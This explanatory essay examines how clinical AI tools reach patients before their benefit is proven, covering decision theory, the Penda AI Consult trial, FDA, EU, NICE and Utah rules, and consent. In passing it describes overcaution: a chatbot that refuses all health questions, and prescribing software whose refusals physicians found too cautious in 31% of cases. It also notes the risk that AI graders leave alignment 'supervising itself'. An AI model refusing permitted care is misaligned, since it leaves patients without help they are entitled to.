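Using the alert for only some patients limits the loss from either mistake. If *M*ₐ and *M*ᵦ are the largest possible regrets of using it for everyone and for no one, the smallest achievable maximum regret without new data is *M*ₐ*M*ᵦ/(*M*ₐ + *M*ᵦ), according to Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Here that is 18/9, or 2, which the hospital achieves by using the alert for a third of its patients. This also creates the comparison group it needs to test whether the alert works. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid such a split. That objection is weaker if the hospital is introducing the alert gradually anyway, since some patients will get it before others.

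Information also has value under this rule, even if no one states a probability. The 90% test reduces the largest regret from 2 to 0.6, or from 3 to 0.6 if the hospital can't divide its patients.

Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case result. If an alert might avert 60 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients or cause 6, maximin rejects it, because rejecting it can't make outcomes worse than they are now. Minimax regret accepts it if the choice is all-or-nothing, because failing to avert 60 bad outcomes would be a larger mistake than causing 6.

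The weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on which possibilities people take seriously. If a cautious committee member insists that the original alert might cause 50 bad outcomes per 1,000, the recommended share of patients falls from a third to about 6%, however unlikely that harm is. Without probabilities, people have to argue about what counts as a credible worst case instead. Someone who can defend even a rough range for *p* should use it. For instance, if the hospital is confident that *p* is between 0.7 and 0.9, using the alert is better than rejecting it throughout that range.

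### Statistical significance and expected benefit

None of these methods depends on whether a result is statistically significant. A significance test limits how often researchers would find an effect when there is none, usually to 5%. Trials commonly accept a 10–20% chance of missing an effect of the size they were designed to find. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that the theory doesn't justify treating the two errors so unequally, and that a test doesn't account for how much patients lose from each.

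Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who must catch a train. One bus gets there in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, and the difference is not significant. The statistician has to take one of them, so they should take the first rather than choose at random. The lack of significance is a reason to collect more data for the next trip.

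Clinics faced a similar choice after the trial of AI Consult, Penda Health's assistant for clinical officers in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If their statistical model and starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more, a range called the 95% credible interval. The result was not significant, but the probability that the tool reduced failures is about 90%, according to a rough calculation from the trial's odds ratio.

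The language model cost $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000. At the central estimate, that is $8 for each treatment failure averted. Michigan Public (2026) reported the per-patient cost and correctly described the question of patient benefit as unanswered, but a clinic manager still has to decide whether to use the tool. On expected benefit alone, almost any reasonable value placed on avoiding a treatment failure would justify using it.

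The $8 figure leaves out installation, maintenance, training and clinicians' time. If the full cost were $1 per patient, each failure averted would cost $200. That is a lot in a clinic where patients spend about $4 on antibiotics, especially as a treatment failure may be no more than a return visit for the same symptoms.

The central estimate also depends on the analysis, because AI Consult had the better average result only after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. Manski notes that in common settings, minimax regret leads to nearly the same choice as picking the treatment with the better average result in the trial. Someone who distrusts the adjustment could therefore apply minimax regret and reject the tool.

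Manski illustrates the harm from significance testing with an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of 99 patients who received them, 19 died, compared with 25 of 100 who did not. The confidence interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 more, and the researchers reported observing "no benefit". Manski is right that the data were suggestive and that standard care for a new disease had no record of success to justify preferring it. But RECOVERY, a British trial with about 5,000 patients in this comparison, later found that 23% died with the drugs and 22% without them. Choosing the drugs on the early evidence could have been reasonable and still not have saved lives, so such a decision should come with a plan to collect more data.

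Significance is also a poor guide to how large a study needs to be. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model that spares 9 in 100 men a biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers. A study of 600 men would be enough to estimate this, but proving a significant advantage at a threshold of 7.5% would take about 12,000. Manski and Tetenov reconsidered a melanoma trial that assigned 1,939 patients to lymph node surgery or observation. They calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment within a level the trial's designers had implicitly accepted.

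### Adopting now or waiting

The argument for adopting a system on its expected benefit is strongest when the estimate includes everything that matters. Vickers and colleagues assume it does when they advise choosing the option with the highest expected value, however small its advantage. They also say that they would compare only drugs that trials had already shown to be beneficial. Researchers can count most of the consequences of a risk model used to decide who gets a familiar biopsy, but not those of an assistant that comments on every diagnosis and prescription.

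In the Penda trial, a death counts as one treatment failure, the same as a return visit. Suppose AI Consult averts 50 failures per 10,000 patients but also causes one extra death. If a death is as bad as 50 return visits, that death cancels the whole benefit. The trial was far too small to detect such an increase in deaths. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians could lose skills through sustained reliance on the tool, which a trial of under three months was unlikely to detect.

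But unmeasured effects can be good as well as bad. The tool might prevent one death per 10,000 patients, and the trial could not have detected that either. The possibility of rare harm is a reason to wait only if something, such as a known way for the software to fail or a similar product that has injured patients, suggests that it outweighs the possible rare benefits.

Optimism about the starting probability is a more general problem. Suppose a sceptic thinks that most tools like AI Consult change treatment failures by only a few per 1,000 in either direction, while an enthusiast expects about 10 fewer. (Both beliefs are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 3, and the sceptic's is centred on zero.) After combining these beliefs with the trial's result, the sceptic expects about 2 fewer failures per 1,000 and the enthusiast about 8. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's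 warning that a Bayesian analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense" if it starts from an inappropriate distribution. People who sell a system or have championed it inside a hospital are likely to start too high. In the alert example, a hospital that believes *p* is 0.8 expects to avert 1.2 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, but if *p* is actually 0.5, it should expect to cause 1.5.

It is safer to start with the record of similar systems, including those that failed. The hospital should also expect the next result to be less impressive than the one that first drew its attention, because vendors rarely advertise disappointing studies.

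Waiting can also harm patients, though nobody can identify which ones. If *p* is 0.8, every 10,000 patients treated without the alert have an expected 12 more bad outcomes than with it. Vickers and colleagues note that people have long used calls for further research to put off practical decisions, most notoriously on tobacco and pollution. Waiting improves the eventual decision only if someone is collecting the missing evidence. If every hospital waits for another to run the study, they all forgo the possible benefit without gaining any evidence.

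Whether to wait also depends on how easily the hospital can stop using the alert. Suppose *p* is 0.7, just above the threshold, and a study elsewhere will show in a year whether the alert helps in hospitals like this one. Using the alert in the meantime averts an expected 0.3 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. If the hospital can switch it off the day the results come out, it should start now. But suppose withdrawal takes two more years, because of a long contract or because staff have stopped doing the checks that the alert replaced. There is a 30% chance that the alert is harmful and causes 6 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. With 1,000 patients a year, the expected harm over the two extra years is 3.6 bad outcomes, twelve times the gain from starting early, so the hospital should wait.

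The hospital can make the alert easier to withdraw. It can insist on the right to end the contract at short notice, and it can keep some wards working without the alert so that staff stay in practice. It can also write down what result would make it stop using the alert, before anyone's reputation depends on keeping it.

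## How regulators permit use before benefit is proven

Most rules for clinical AI don't require proof that patients end up better off. Depending on the country and the product, a company may instead have to show that its software resembles an older device, that clinicians can check the software's advice, that its risks are acceptable, or that the company will collect evidence once patients are using the software.

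### Similarity to an earlier device

In the United States, the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which is usually based on clinical studies. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. Most AI devices take a third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the device has the same intended use as one already legally on the market, called the predicate, and is at least as safe and effective.

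The FDA can clear a new AI program that performs as well as an older one, called the predicate, even if nobody has checked whether either changes a patient's treatment. For example, both might find 90% of wrist fractures on X-rays. This comparison doesn't show whether patients do better than they would with no program at all, so any uncertainty about the predicate's benefit carries over to the new program. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this reliance on predicates among the reasons so few companies test patient outcomes.

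The FDA's 2019 guidance on uncertainty explains when the agency may accept weaker evidence. The reasons include a serious unmet need, a probable benefit that is large compared with the risk, a trial that would be hard to run before launch, and a good prospect of collecting data afterwards. A value-of-information calculation uses similar considerations, but the guidance sets no minimum probability of benefit. It also doesn't apply to most AI devices, because it covers premarket approval and De Novo classification but not 510(k) clearance.

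The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. In that guidance, the FDA had asked developers to show that their software's output was linked to the target condition, that the software processed its inputs correctly, and that the output achieved its purpose in the intended patients. Developers could often show all three with accuracy data. FDA guidance isn't binding, so the legal standard for devices hasn't changed.

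### Decision support that needs no clearance

Some software doesn't go through FDA review because Congress exempted certain decision support from the definition of a medical device in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must use medical information to give recommendations to a health professional, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still cover software intended for patients or caregivers.

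None of these conditions concerns benefit to patients, so a small change in how the FDA interprets them can determine whether a company needs any evidence. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its interpretation. It no longer lists support for time-critical decisions as a reason to treat software as a device, the National Law Review reports. It also said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define that phrase.

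The first change matters for sepsis alerts because urgency alone no longer disqualifies them from the exemption, though they must still meet its other conditions. The exemption replaces the regulator's review with a professional's, which can catch only some problems. A nurse can see that a high lactate result triggered an alert in a patient with a known reason for it, but can't see how many cases of sepsis the model misses.

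### Use while outcome data are collected

In January 2026, the FDA opened a pilot that lets companies sell some devices before authorisation while they gather data on patient outcomes (*TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*). The agency expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas: early risk factors for heart and kidney disease, such as high blood pressure; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, including diabetes; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. A device must not have the potential for serious risk, and patients must use it as part of outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.

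Manufacturers can join without first proving that their device benefits patients. The FDA considers whether there is "a reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit", and how the manufacturer plans to collect data. It expects manufacturers to use that data to apply for authorisation later. Until then, it may choose not to enforce the authorisation requirement or, possibly, the rules on informed consent and ethics boards. Some patients could therefore contribute to the evidence on an unproven device without the protections research participants normally have.

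The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that was due to start on 5 July 2026. According to JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*, payment under ACCESS depends partly on outcomes, and Medicare publishes risk-adjusted results. This gives companies a better incentive than payment per use would.

How much the data can show will depend on what they are compared with. The FDA suggests that applicants send performance goals and a statistical analysis plan for patient outcomes, but it does not list a comparison group. Suppose a company sets a goal for 40% of its depression app's users to improve within three months, and 45% do. If 45% of similar patients would have improved with ordinary care, the app has met its goal without improving on ordinary care. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway.

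### Risks that a benefit must justify

Manufacturers in most countries follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A manufacturer decides in advance which risks are acceptable, lists the ways its device could hurt someone, and reduces each risk through safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training.

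A risk that remains above the manufacturer's limit is acceptable only if reducing it further is impracticable and data and literature support the conclusion that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. Otherwise, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use. The manufacturer must also weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits.

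This calculation can go wrong if the benefit is only assumed. Suppose a company expects its sepsis alert to cause four deaths a year through unnecessary treatment. It also expects 500 patients with sepsis to be treated earlier, which it thinks will save one in 50 of them, or ten lives, so the risk looks acceptable. But if staff would have treated 400 of those patients just as early without the alert, the alert saves only two lives and causes four deaths.

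The standard requires supporting evidence, so an assumption is not enough, but it doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. Manufacturers also set their own limits for acceptable risk. The definition of benefit includes a positive impact on patient management as well as on health, so a manufacturer could count faster treatment as a benefit before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer.

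The European Union's Medical Device Regulation similarly defines clinical benefit in terms of measurable outcomes relevant to patients, but these include outcomes related to diagnosis, and an effect on patient management also counts. A company selling fracture-detection software can therefore argue that a more accurate diagnosis is itself the benefit. Manufacturers must clinically evaluate every device, justify the amount of evidence and continue the evaluation after launch. Independent organisations called notified bodies check this work except for the lowest-risk devices, which include little diagnostic software.

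The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body. These duties cover areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but don't include a separate test of whether patients benefit. Under the Act's original timetable, they apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed that most of the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

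### Conditional use in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments and devices to use. In 2022 it introduced early value assessment for promising technologies with limited evidence. Its committee can recommend that hospitals use a product for a fixed period while they collect more evidence, use it only in research, or not use it. When the committee recommends use for a fixed period, NICE publishes a plan with the questions to answer and ways to study them, and it reviews the results when the period ends.

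DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, went through this process. It analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whom doctors have referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. If it can safely rule out cancer in some patients, fewer will need to see a dermatologist. In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use over three years while the health service gathers evidence. Such conditional recommendations are not automatic. NICE limited a competing product, Moleanalyzer pro, to research in the same month, and had done the same in 2023 with AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer.

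One of the main gaps in the evidence on DERM concerned people with black or brown skin, and routine use may fill it slowly. Suppose a hospital assesses 10,000 patients, including 300 with black or brown skin, of whom three have skin cancer. Even if DERM missed 40% of cancers in such patients on average, it would have about a one in five chance of finding all three. To measure its accuracy in these patients reliably, hospitals would have to pool their results, or a study would have to recruit these patients deliberately.

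### General-purpose chatbots in Australia

People use general-purpose chatbots for medical advice whether or not the developer sells them for that purpose. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration says that a general-purpose AI system may be a medical device if it is used for a medical purpose. According to Williams and colleagues, developers must therefore either stop people from seeking health support through their products or show that the products are safe for it. Both are difficult, because a chatbot that refuses every health question would turn away someone asking whether chest pain is an emergency, and the range of possible questions is too wide to test completely.

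Williams and colleagues propose that regulators ask developers for "alignment plausibility", a structured argument that the developer's specified values, training methods and oversight after launch are together consistent with good outcomes for patients. They compare this with biological plausibility, the explanation of how a drug or device should work that normally accompanies clinical results. Such an argument would help regulators spot a system trained on the wrong goal. But a plausible mechanism does not guarantee benefit. Some drugs for irregular heartbeats had one and still increased deaths. Williams and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence from before and after launch.

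### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah allows companies to test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions for it. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the software selects from treatments that physicians have approved in advance. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

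- **First 100 patients.** Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- **Up to 500 patients.** The software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- **Later patients.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the software and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state. A severe adverse event at any stage suspends automatic prescribing and restores full physician review.

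The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months. It prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and from selling patients' data. It also requires labels on any advertising to patients and disclosure of any sponsorship, which addresses the kind of hidden payment behind Practice Fusion's opioid alert. The contract cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review.

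### What each stage could detect

If the software's prescriptions seriously harm 3% of patients, the chance that 100 patients in a row escape serious harm is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A first stage with no serious harm among 100 patients is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with no events at that confidence level is three divided by the number of patients.

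The table shows the chance of seeing at least one event at each stage. The third-stage calculation is based on an assumed 1,000 prescriptions a month for nine months, about the longest that stage can last within the year, which would result in 900 reviews.

| True rate of the event | 100 patients | 500 patients | 900 sampled prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 59% |
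| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Highest rate compatible with no events | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The first stage can reveal frequent serious mistakes, but has only a one in ten chance of revealing a problem that affects one patient in 1,000. Nolla would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing such a problem even once.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every problem. If they notice 80%, finding no problems in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, instead of 3.0%. The first stage also tests for errors rather than harm, because patients receive only the prescriptions that two physicians have approved. Even a dangerous system might hurt nobody until the second stage, when the physicians review prescriptions only after patients have received them.

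In the third stage, a monthly sample can measure how common errors are but cannot protect most individual patients. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the 9,000 prescriptions in the example would include about nine errors, and the sample would miss eight of them on average. Physicians must also review every reported side effect, which helps when patients notice harm, such as a severe rash. This helps less when a patient has a condition other than acne and assumes that the cream needs more time.

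Common side effects are hard to attribute to the software because dermatologists' prescriptions cause them too. If 20% of patients got irritated skin from dermatologists' prescriptions and 25% from the software's, researchers would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Neither the state nor the company describes a comparison group.

The limits on what the software can prescribe probably protect patients more than the counting does. It can choose only creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and must turn away or refer people who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A small first stage is reasonable for mild treatments, but 100 patients would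 be far too few for a drug that can stop the heart. The exclusions also depend on accurate information, and a patient who doesn't yet know they are pregnant will answer wrongly.

### What agreement with physicians measures

Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%. A system whose true rate is 93%, below the state's requirement, would pass a 100-case test about 29% of the time.

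The score also depends on the rule for counting agreement when two physicians review a case. Suppose each physician agrees with the software 95% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated. Both will agree with it in about 90% of cases, and at least one will in 99.75%. The same software could fail if both must agree and pass easily if only one must.

In Utah's first prescribing pilot, software from Doctronic has assessed requests to refill existing prescriptions since late 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended a refill in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. This second review could raise the agreement rate but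 not lower it, because no one rechecked refills that the first physician may have approved too readily.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians also considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious, and a founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That could spare patients needless delays, but it would also tune the software to the judgement of the people who grade it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, saying it had learned of the pilot only after the launch.

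Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, spread over about 190 drugs. The state has since raised this to 250 in each group of medications, enough to rule out an error rate above about 1.2% in a group if reviewers find no errors. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, one of the heart drugs that increased deaths in the 1991 trial.

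Agreement with physicians is a proxy for patient benefit, as it was for Watson for Oncology, though software that only matches physicians could still help people who would otherwise get no care. Nolla makes this argument for its app, which starts at $4.99 a month. Testing it would require knowing how many users would have seen a doctor anyway and whether users' skin improved. The state says that regular reports from pilots like Nolla's cover agreement rates, safety blocks, referrals and complaints, but it does not list whether the acne cleared. Acne creams usually need two to three months to take full effect, while the pilot's first stage can end after four weeks.

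Doctronic's pilot was also slow to produce evidence of benefit. About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted no serious safety incidents but said the state did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits", because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and state law allows up to two 12-month extensions. A state that leaves outcome measures until later phases may therefore have to decide on an extension before it has their results.

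## What standard of proof to demand

A hospital or regulator can require a trial showing that patients do better before anyone relies on a system. It can instead allow the system to be used on condition that this produces evidence, or accept a reasoned argument that the system is likely to help. People who favour different standards often have different systems in mind, which explains part of their disagreement.

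### Outcome trials before routine use

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 AI devices had been evaluated on patient outcomes, and they argue that nobody should call medical AI life-saving until researchers have "life-tested" it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* calls evidence of better outcomes "a prerequisite to implementation" if the goal is to benefit patients. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* concludes that "no benchmark can replace RCTs" (randomised controlled trials), because a language model might imitate a good clinician perfectly and still do harm, for example by becoming one more barrier between patients and human clinicians.

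History supports them. Computer-aided mammography spread across the United States before large studies found little gain from it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* adds the example of software that interprets recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour. In a randomised trial, the software did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies.

Supporters of this standard do not always apply it strictly. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* demands "unequivocal improvement in clinically relevant outcomes", then cites polyp detection as a good example of the path into practice. Trials had shown that polyp detection software finds more adenomas, but not that it prevents cancer.

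Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Under this plan, a device could still reach some patients before anyone knew whether it helped them. A minimum of 2,000 is also too low for many systems. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to about 15%. If only 2% of patients have a bad outcome, as at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the change.

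### The cost of waiting for a trial

Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the Penda trial, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failure would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and the clinics would probably have replaced the underlying model long before then. *Clinical deployment environments* notes that an algorithm, unlike a medicine's active ingredient, changes over time. A single trial therefore can't establish that an algorithm will keep working or that it works everywhere.

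Delay may do the most harm where care is scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought it was a cold until AI Consult flagged the baby's fast heart rate, then listened to the heart and heard a sign of a possible defect, which a specialist confirmed. One story can't establish an average benefit, but a count of treatment failures over 14 days could easily miss a benefit of this kind.

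Supporters of trials can reply that trials are slow mainly when bad outcomes are rare. Penda enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in 12 weeks, but the journal accepted the paper almost 11 months after the last enrolment. Researchers can also test a policy of using a regularly updated tool, with fixed checks for each update, rather than testing a single version.

A shortage of doctors makes good advice more valuable, but it also leaves fewer people to catch bad advice. If staff in one hospital catch 90% of a tool's dangerous errors and staff in another catch 50%, the same tool will harm five times as many patients in the second. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that countries without the means to assess imported software may become testing grounds for it.

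Requiring an outcome trial before adoption is most reasonable when bad outcomes are common and appear soon, or when a mistake could cause serious harm. Requiring one for every system would keep many tools out of use because their benefits are too modest for any affordable trial to detect.

### Permission to use while learning

Taj and colleagues recommend "cautious, monitored adoption" until outcome trials arrive. Such adoption differs from ordinary adoption only if the hospital sets out to learn from it and is prepared to stop using the system.

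Evaluation can begin with silent running, in which the software processes live patient data but staff don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust that ran its chest X-ray software this way, then used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents. Silent running can reveal missed cases and false alarms with little risk to patients, but it can't measure benefit because nobody acts on the output.

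It is also hard to know what to do in a silent trial when the hidden output looks urgent. In Penda's control group, the hidden tool flagged a young adult with chest pain who later died. A hospital could have someone review the most serious hidden warnings, but the patients would then no longer be receiving ordinary care, which would weaken the comparison. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on silent trials, and methods vary widely.

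The next step can be a randomised roll-out, such as a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the software and wards switch to it in random order until all have it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for such a trial at four South Korean hospitals. This design suits a hospital that cannot train all its staff at once. Because more wards have the software in later months, the analysis must separate the software's effect from other changes over time.

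The hospital also needs stopping rules. If a team checks its accumulating results five times and uses the usual 5% significance test each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The team should decide in advance how often to look and what result would make it stop. The rules can require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit, as long as switching the software off restores the old care.

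The main objection is that hospitals will use the software without ever learning from it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. One answer is to make permission expire unless the hospital reports results by a set date. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, also wants trials to specify in advance what must happen when the model changes, and to evaluate the whole course of care, including follow-up.

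### Equipoise

A randomised roll-out leaves part of a patient's care to chance, which needs a justification. The usual one is equipoise, or honest uncertainty about which option is better. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* explains that the original version, by the legal scholar Charles Fried, required each investigator to be indifferent between the options. Benjamin Freedman's later version, clinical equipoise, requires only that the community of experts disagree.

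The choice between these versions matters for AI because clinicians often like a tool before anyone knows whether it helps patients. In a survey by Korom and colleagues, every respondent who had AI Consult said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. Under Fried's version, it would have been wrong for those clinicians to take part in the later randomised trial, but Freedman's would have allowed it because the evidence of benefit came mostly from notes and experts could still disagree about the effect on patients.

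In *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011) treat clinical equipoise as a standard of evidence. An ethics committee asks whether experts would still disagree if they all knew the existing evidence. If so, patients in the control group are not knowingly given worse care. A separate rule protects individual patients by forbidding a doctor to enrol them or keep them in the trial if this would be medically irresponsible and colleagues would probably agree that it was.

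Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject equipoise. They argue that research aims at knowledge and care aims at the patient's good, so a doctor's duty of care should not govern research. Paul Miller and Charles Weijer reply that doctors would then have to set aside their obligations to their own patients during a study. When a trial randomises whole wards, researchers may have no relationship with the patients, so Binik and colleagues base the equipoise requirement for such trials on the state's duty to the people it allows researchers to study.

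A study needs more than equipoise to be worth doing. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* cites Nicolas Fillion's further condition that a trial should be able to resolve the uncertainty, or at least help resolve it. If twenty hospitals each run a small before-and-after pilot, all of them may begin in equipoise and still be uncertain afterwards.

*Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* argues that equipoise is less useful for judging newer trial designs, such as adaptive and "immortal" trials. Clinical AI that changes every few months presents a similar problem, because experts may agree about last year's version but have no informed opinion about the current one.

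### When learning becomes research that needs consent

Penda's two studies tested the same tool days apart but handled consent differently. For the study of notes, the ethics committee required nothing beyond Penda's general consent form. It reasoned that patients were receiving the care they would have received anyway during the roll-out, and that the researchers were using routine data without names. The researchers analysed only the 77.7% of eligible visits in which patients had agreed to the form. But the form covered the use of data and follow-up calls, so a patient who refused could still see a clinician whose decisions AI Consult was checking.

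In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues asked patients for consent, and 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined. Those who declined may still have seen a clinician who was using the AI, because the trial randomised clinicians, who could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool.

As the committee's reasoning shows, Penda would not have needed research consent if it had given the tool to every clinician and studied nothing. Strict consent rules can therefore discourage hospitals from studying a tool but not from adopting it. But if calling a lottery a "roll-out" removes the need for consent, a company could test an unproven product on patients without their knowledge. OpenAI, whose model Penda was using, funded the study of notes.

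*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* describes the clearest case for waiving individual consent, which is low-risk trials that randomly assign patients to treatments already in common use when the choice between them would otherwise be arbitrary. A trial of a new AI system doesn't fit this description well, because the system isn't yet in common use.

The four Korean hospitals waived consent for their cardiac arrest trial. The protocol gives three reasons:

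- The software poses minimal risk, because it adds optional recommendations without changing clinicians' workflow or authority.
- Patients keep their access to standard care.
- Asking every inpatient is not feasible and could bias the sample.

The last reason is strong, since the patients most likely to have a cardiac arrest may be too ill to answer. The first is weaker, because an alert can prevent a cardiac arrest only by changing what somebody does, and those changes can also cause harm. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* mentions a trial of a kidney injury alert that showed possible harm in some settings.

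A study can reasonably be treated as research if it exposes patients to something the hospital would not otherwise have adopted, or adds procedures or risks to gain knowledge. Patients should then be asked for consent unless a committee independent of the developer finds that asking is impracticable and the added risk is minimal. In other studies, the hospital can still tell patients about the study and let them withhold their data.

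### Structured arguments where outcomes cannot yet exist

A product has no outcome data until patients use it, and some harms take months to appear. Engineers in other industries handle this problem with a safety case, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined environment. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that reviewers can challenge. An assurance case extends the method to claims other than safety.

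Alignment plausibility, the proposal by Williams and colleagues, is an assurance case for health AI. They model it on the way society comes to trust human therapists, who follow a professional code, train for years and work under supervision. Their example is TheraGPT, a fictional therapy chatbot, whose developer must support three claims:

- **Values.** The developer has written down what good care requires, in enough detail to settle clinical questions. For instance, the chatbot should gently challenge a distorted belief instead of repeating it.
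- **Training.** The training data and rewards teach those values, and tests at each stage confirm it.
- **Oversight.** Someone follows conversations over weeks and months, looks for signs such as growing dependence, and has a way to report and correct problems.

According to Williams and colleagues, the developer of a therapy chatbot must argue that the system can be trusted even when nothing stops it from doing harm, because two other kinds of safety argument are inadequate. The developer cannot argue that the chatbot is incapable of harm, because it can plainly produce a harmful reply. Arguing that filters will prevent harm is not enough either, because a patient can become dependent through hundreds of messages that each look harmless. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from trust is the one the field is currently least equipped to make.

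A drug's biological plausibility rests on a mature body of physiology. Williams and colleagues write that the corresponding science for alignment "does not yet exist at comparable depth". They consider this a reason to adopt the standard now, because a demanding standard would push developers to build the missing tests.

That may happen, but developers can also easily claim to have met a standard that nobody can measure. The proposal lets them choose their own metrics, although regulators could set minimum expectations. Williams and colleagues themselves warn that when language models grade other models, alignment may be "effectively supervising itself".

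### Could plausibility stand in for benefit?

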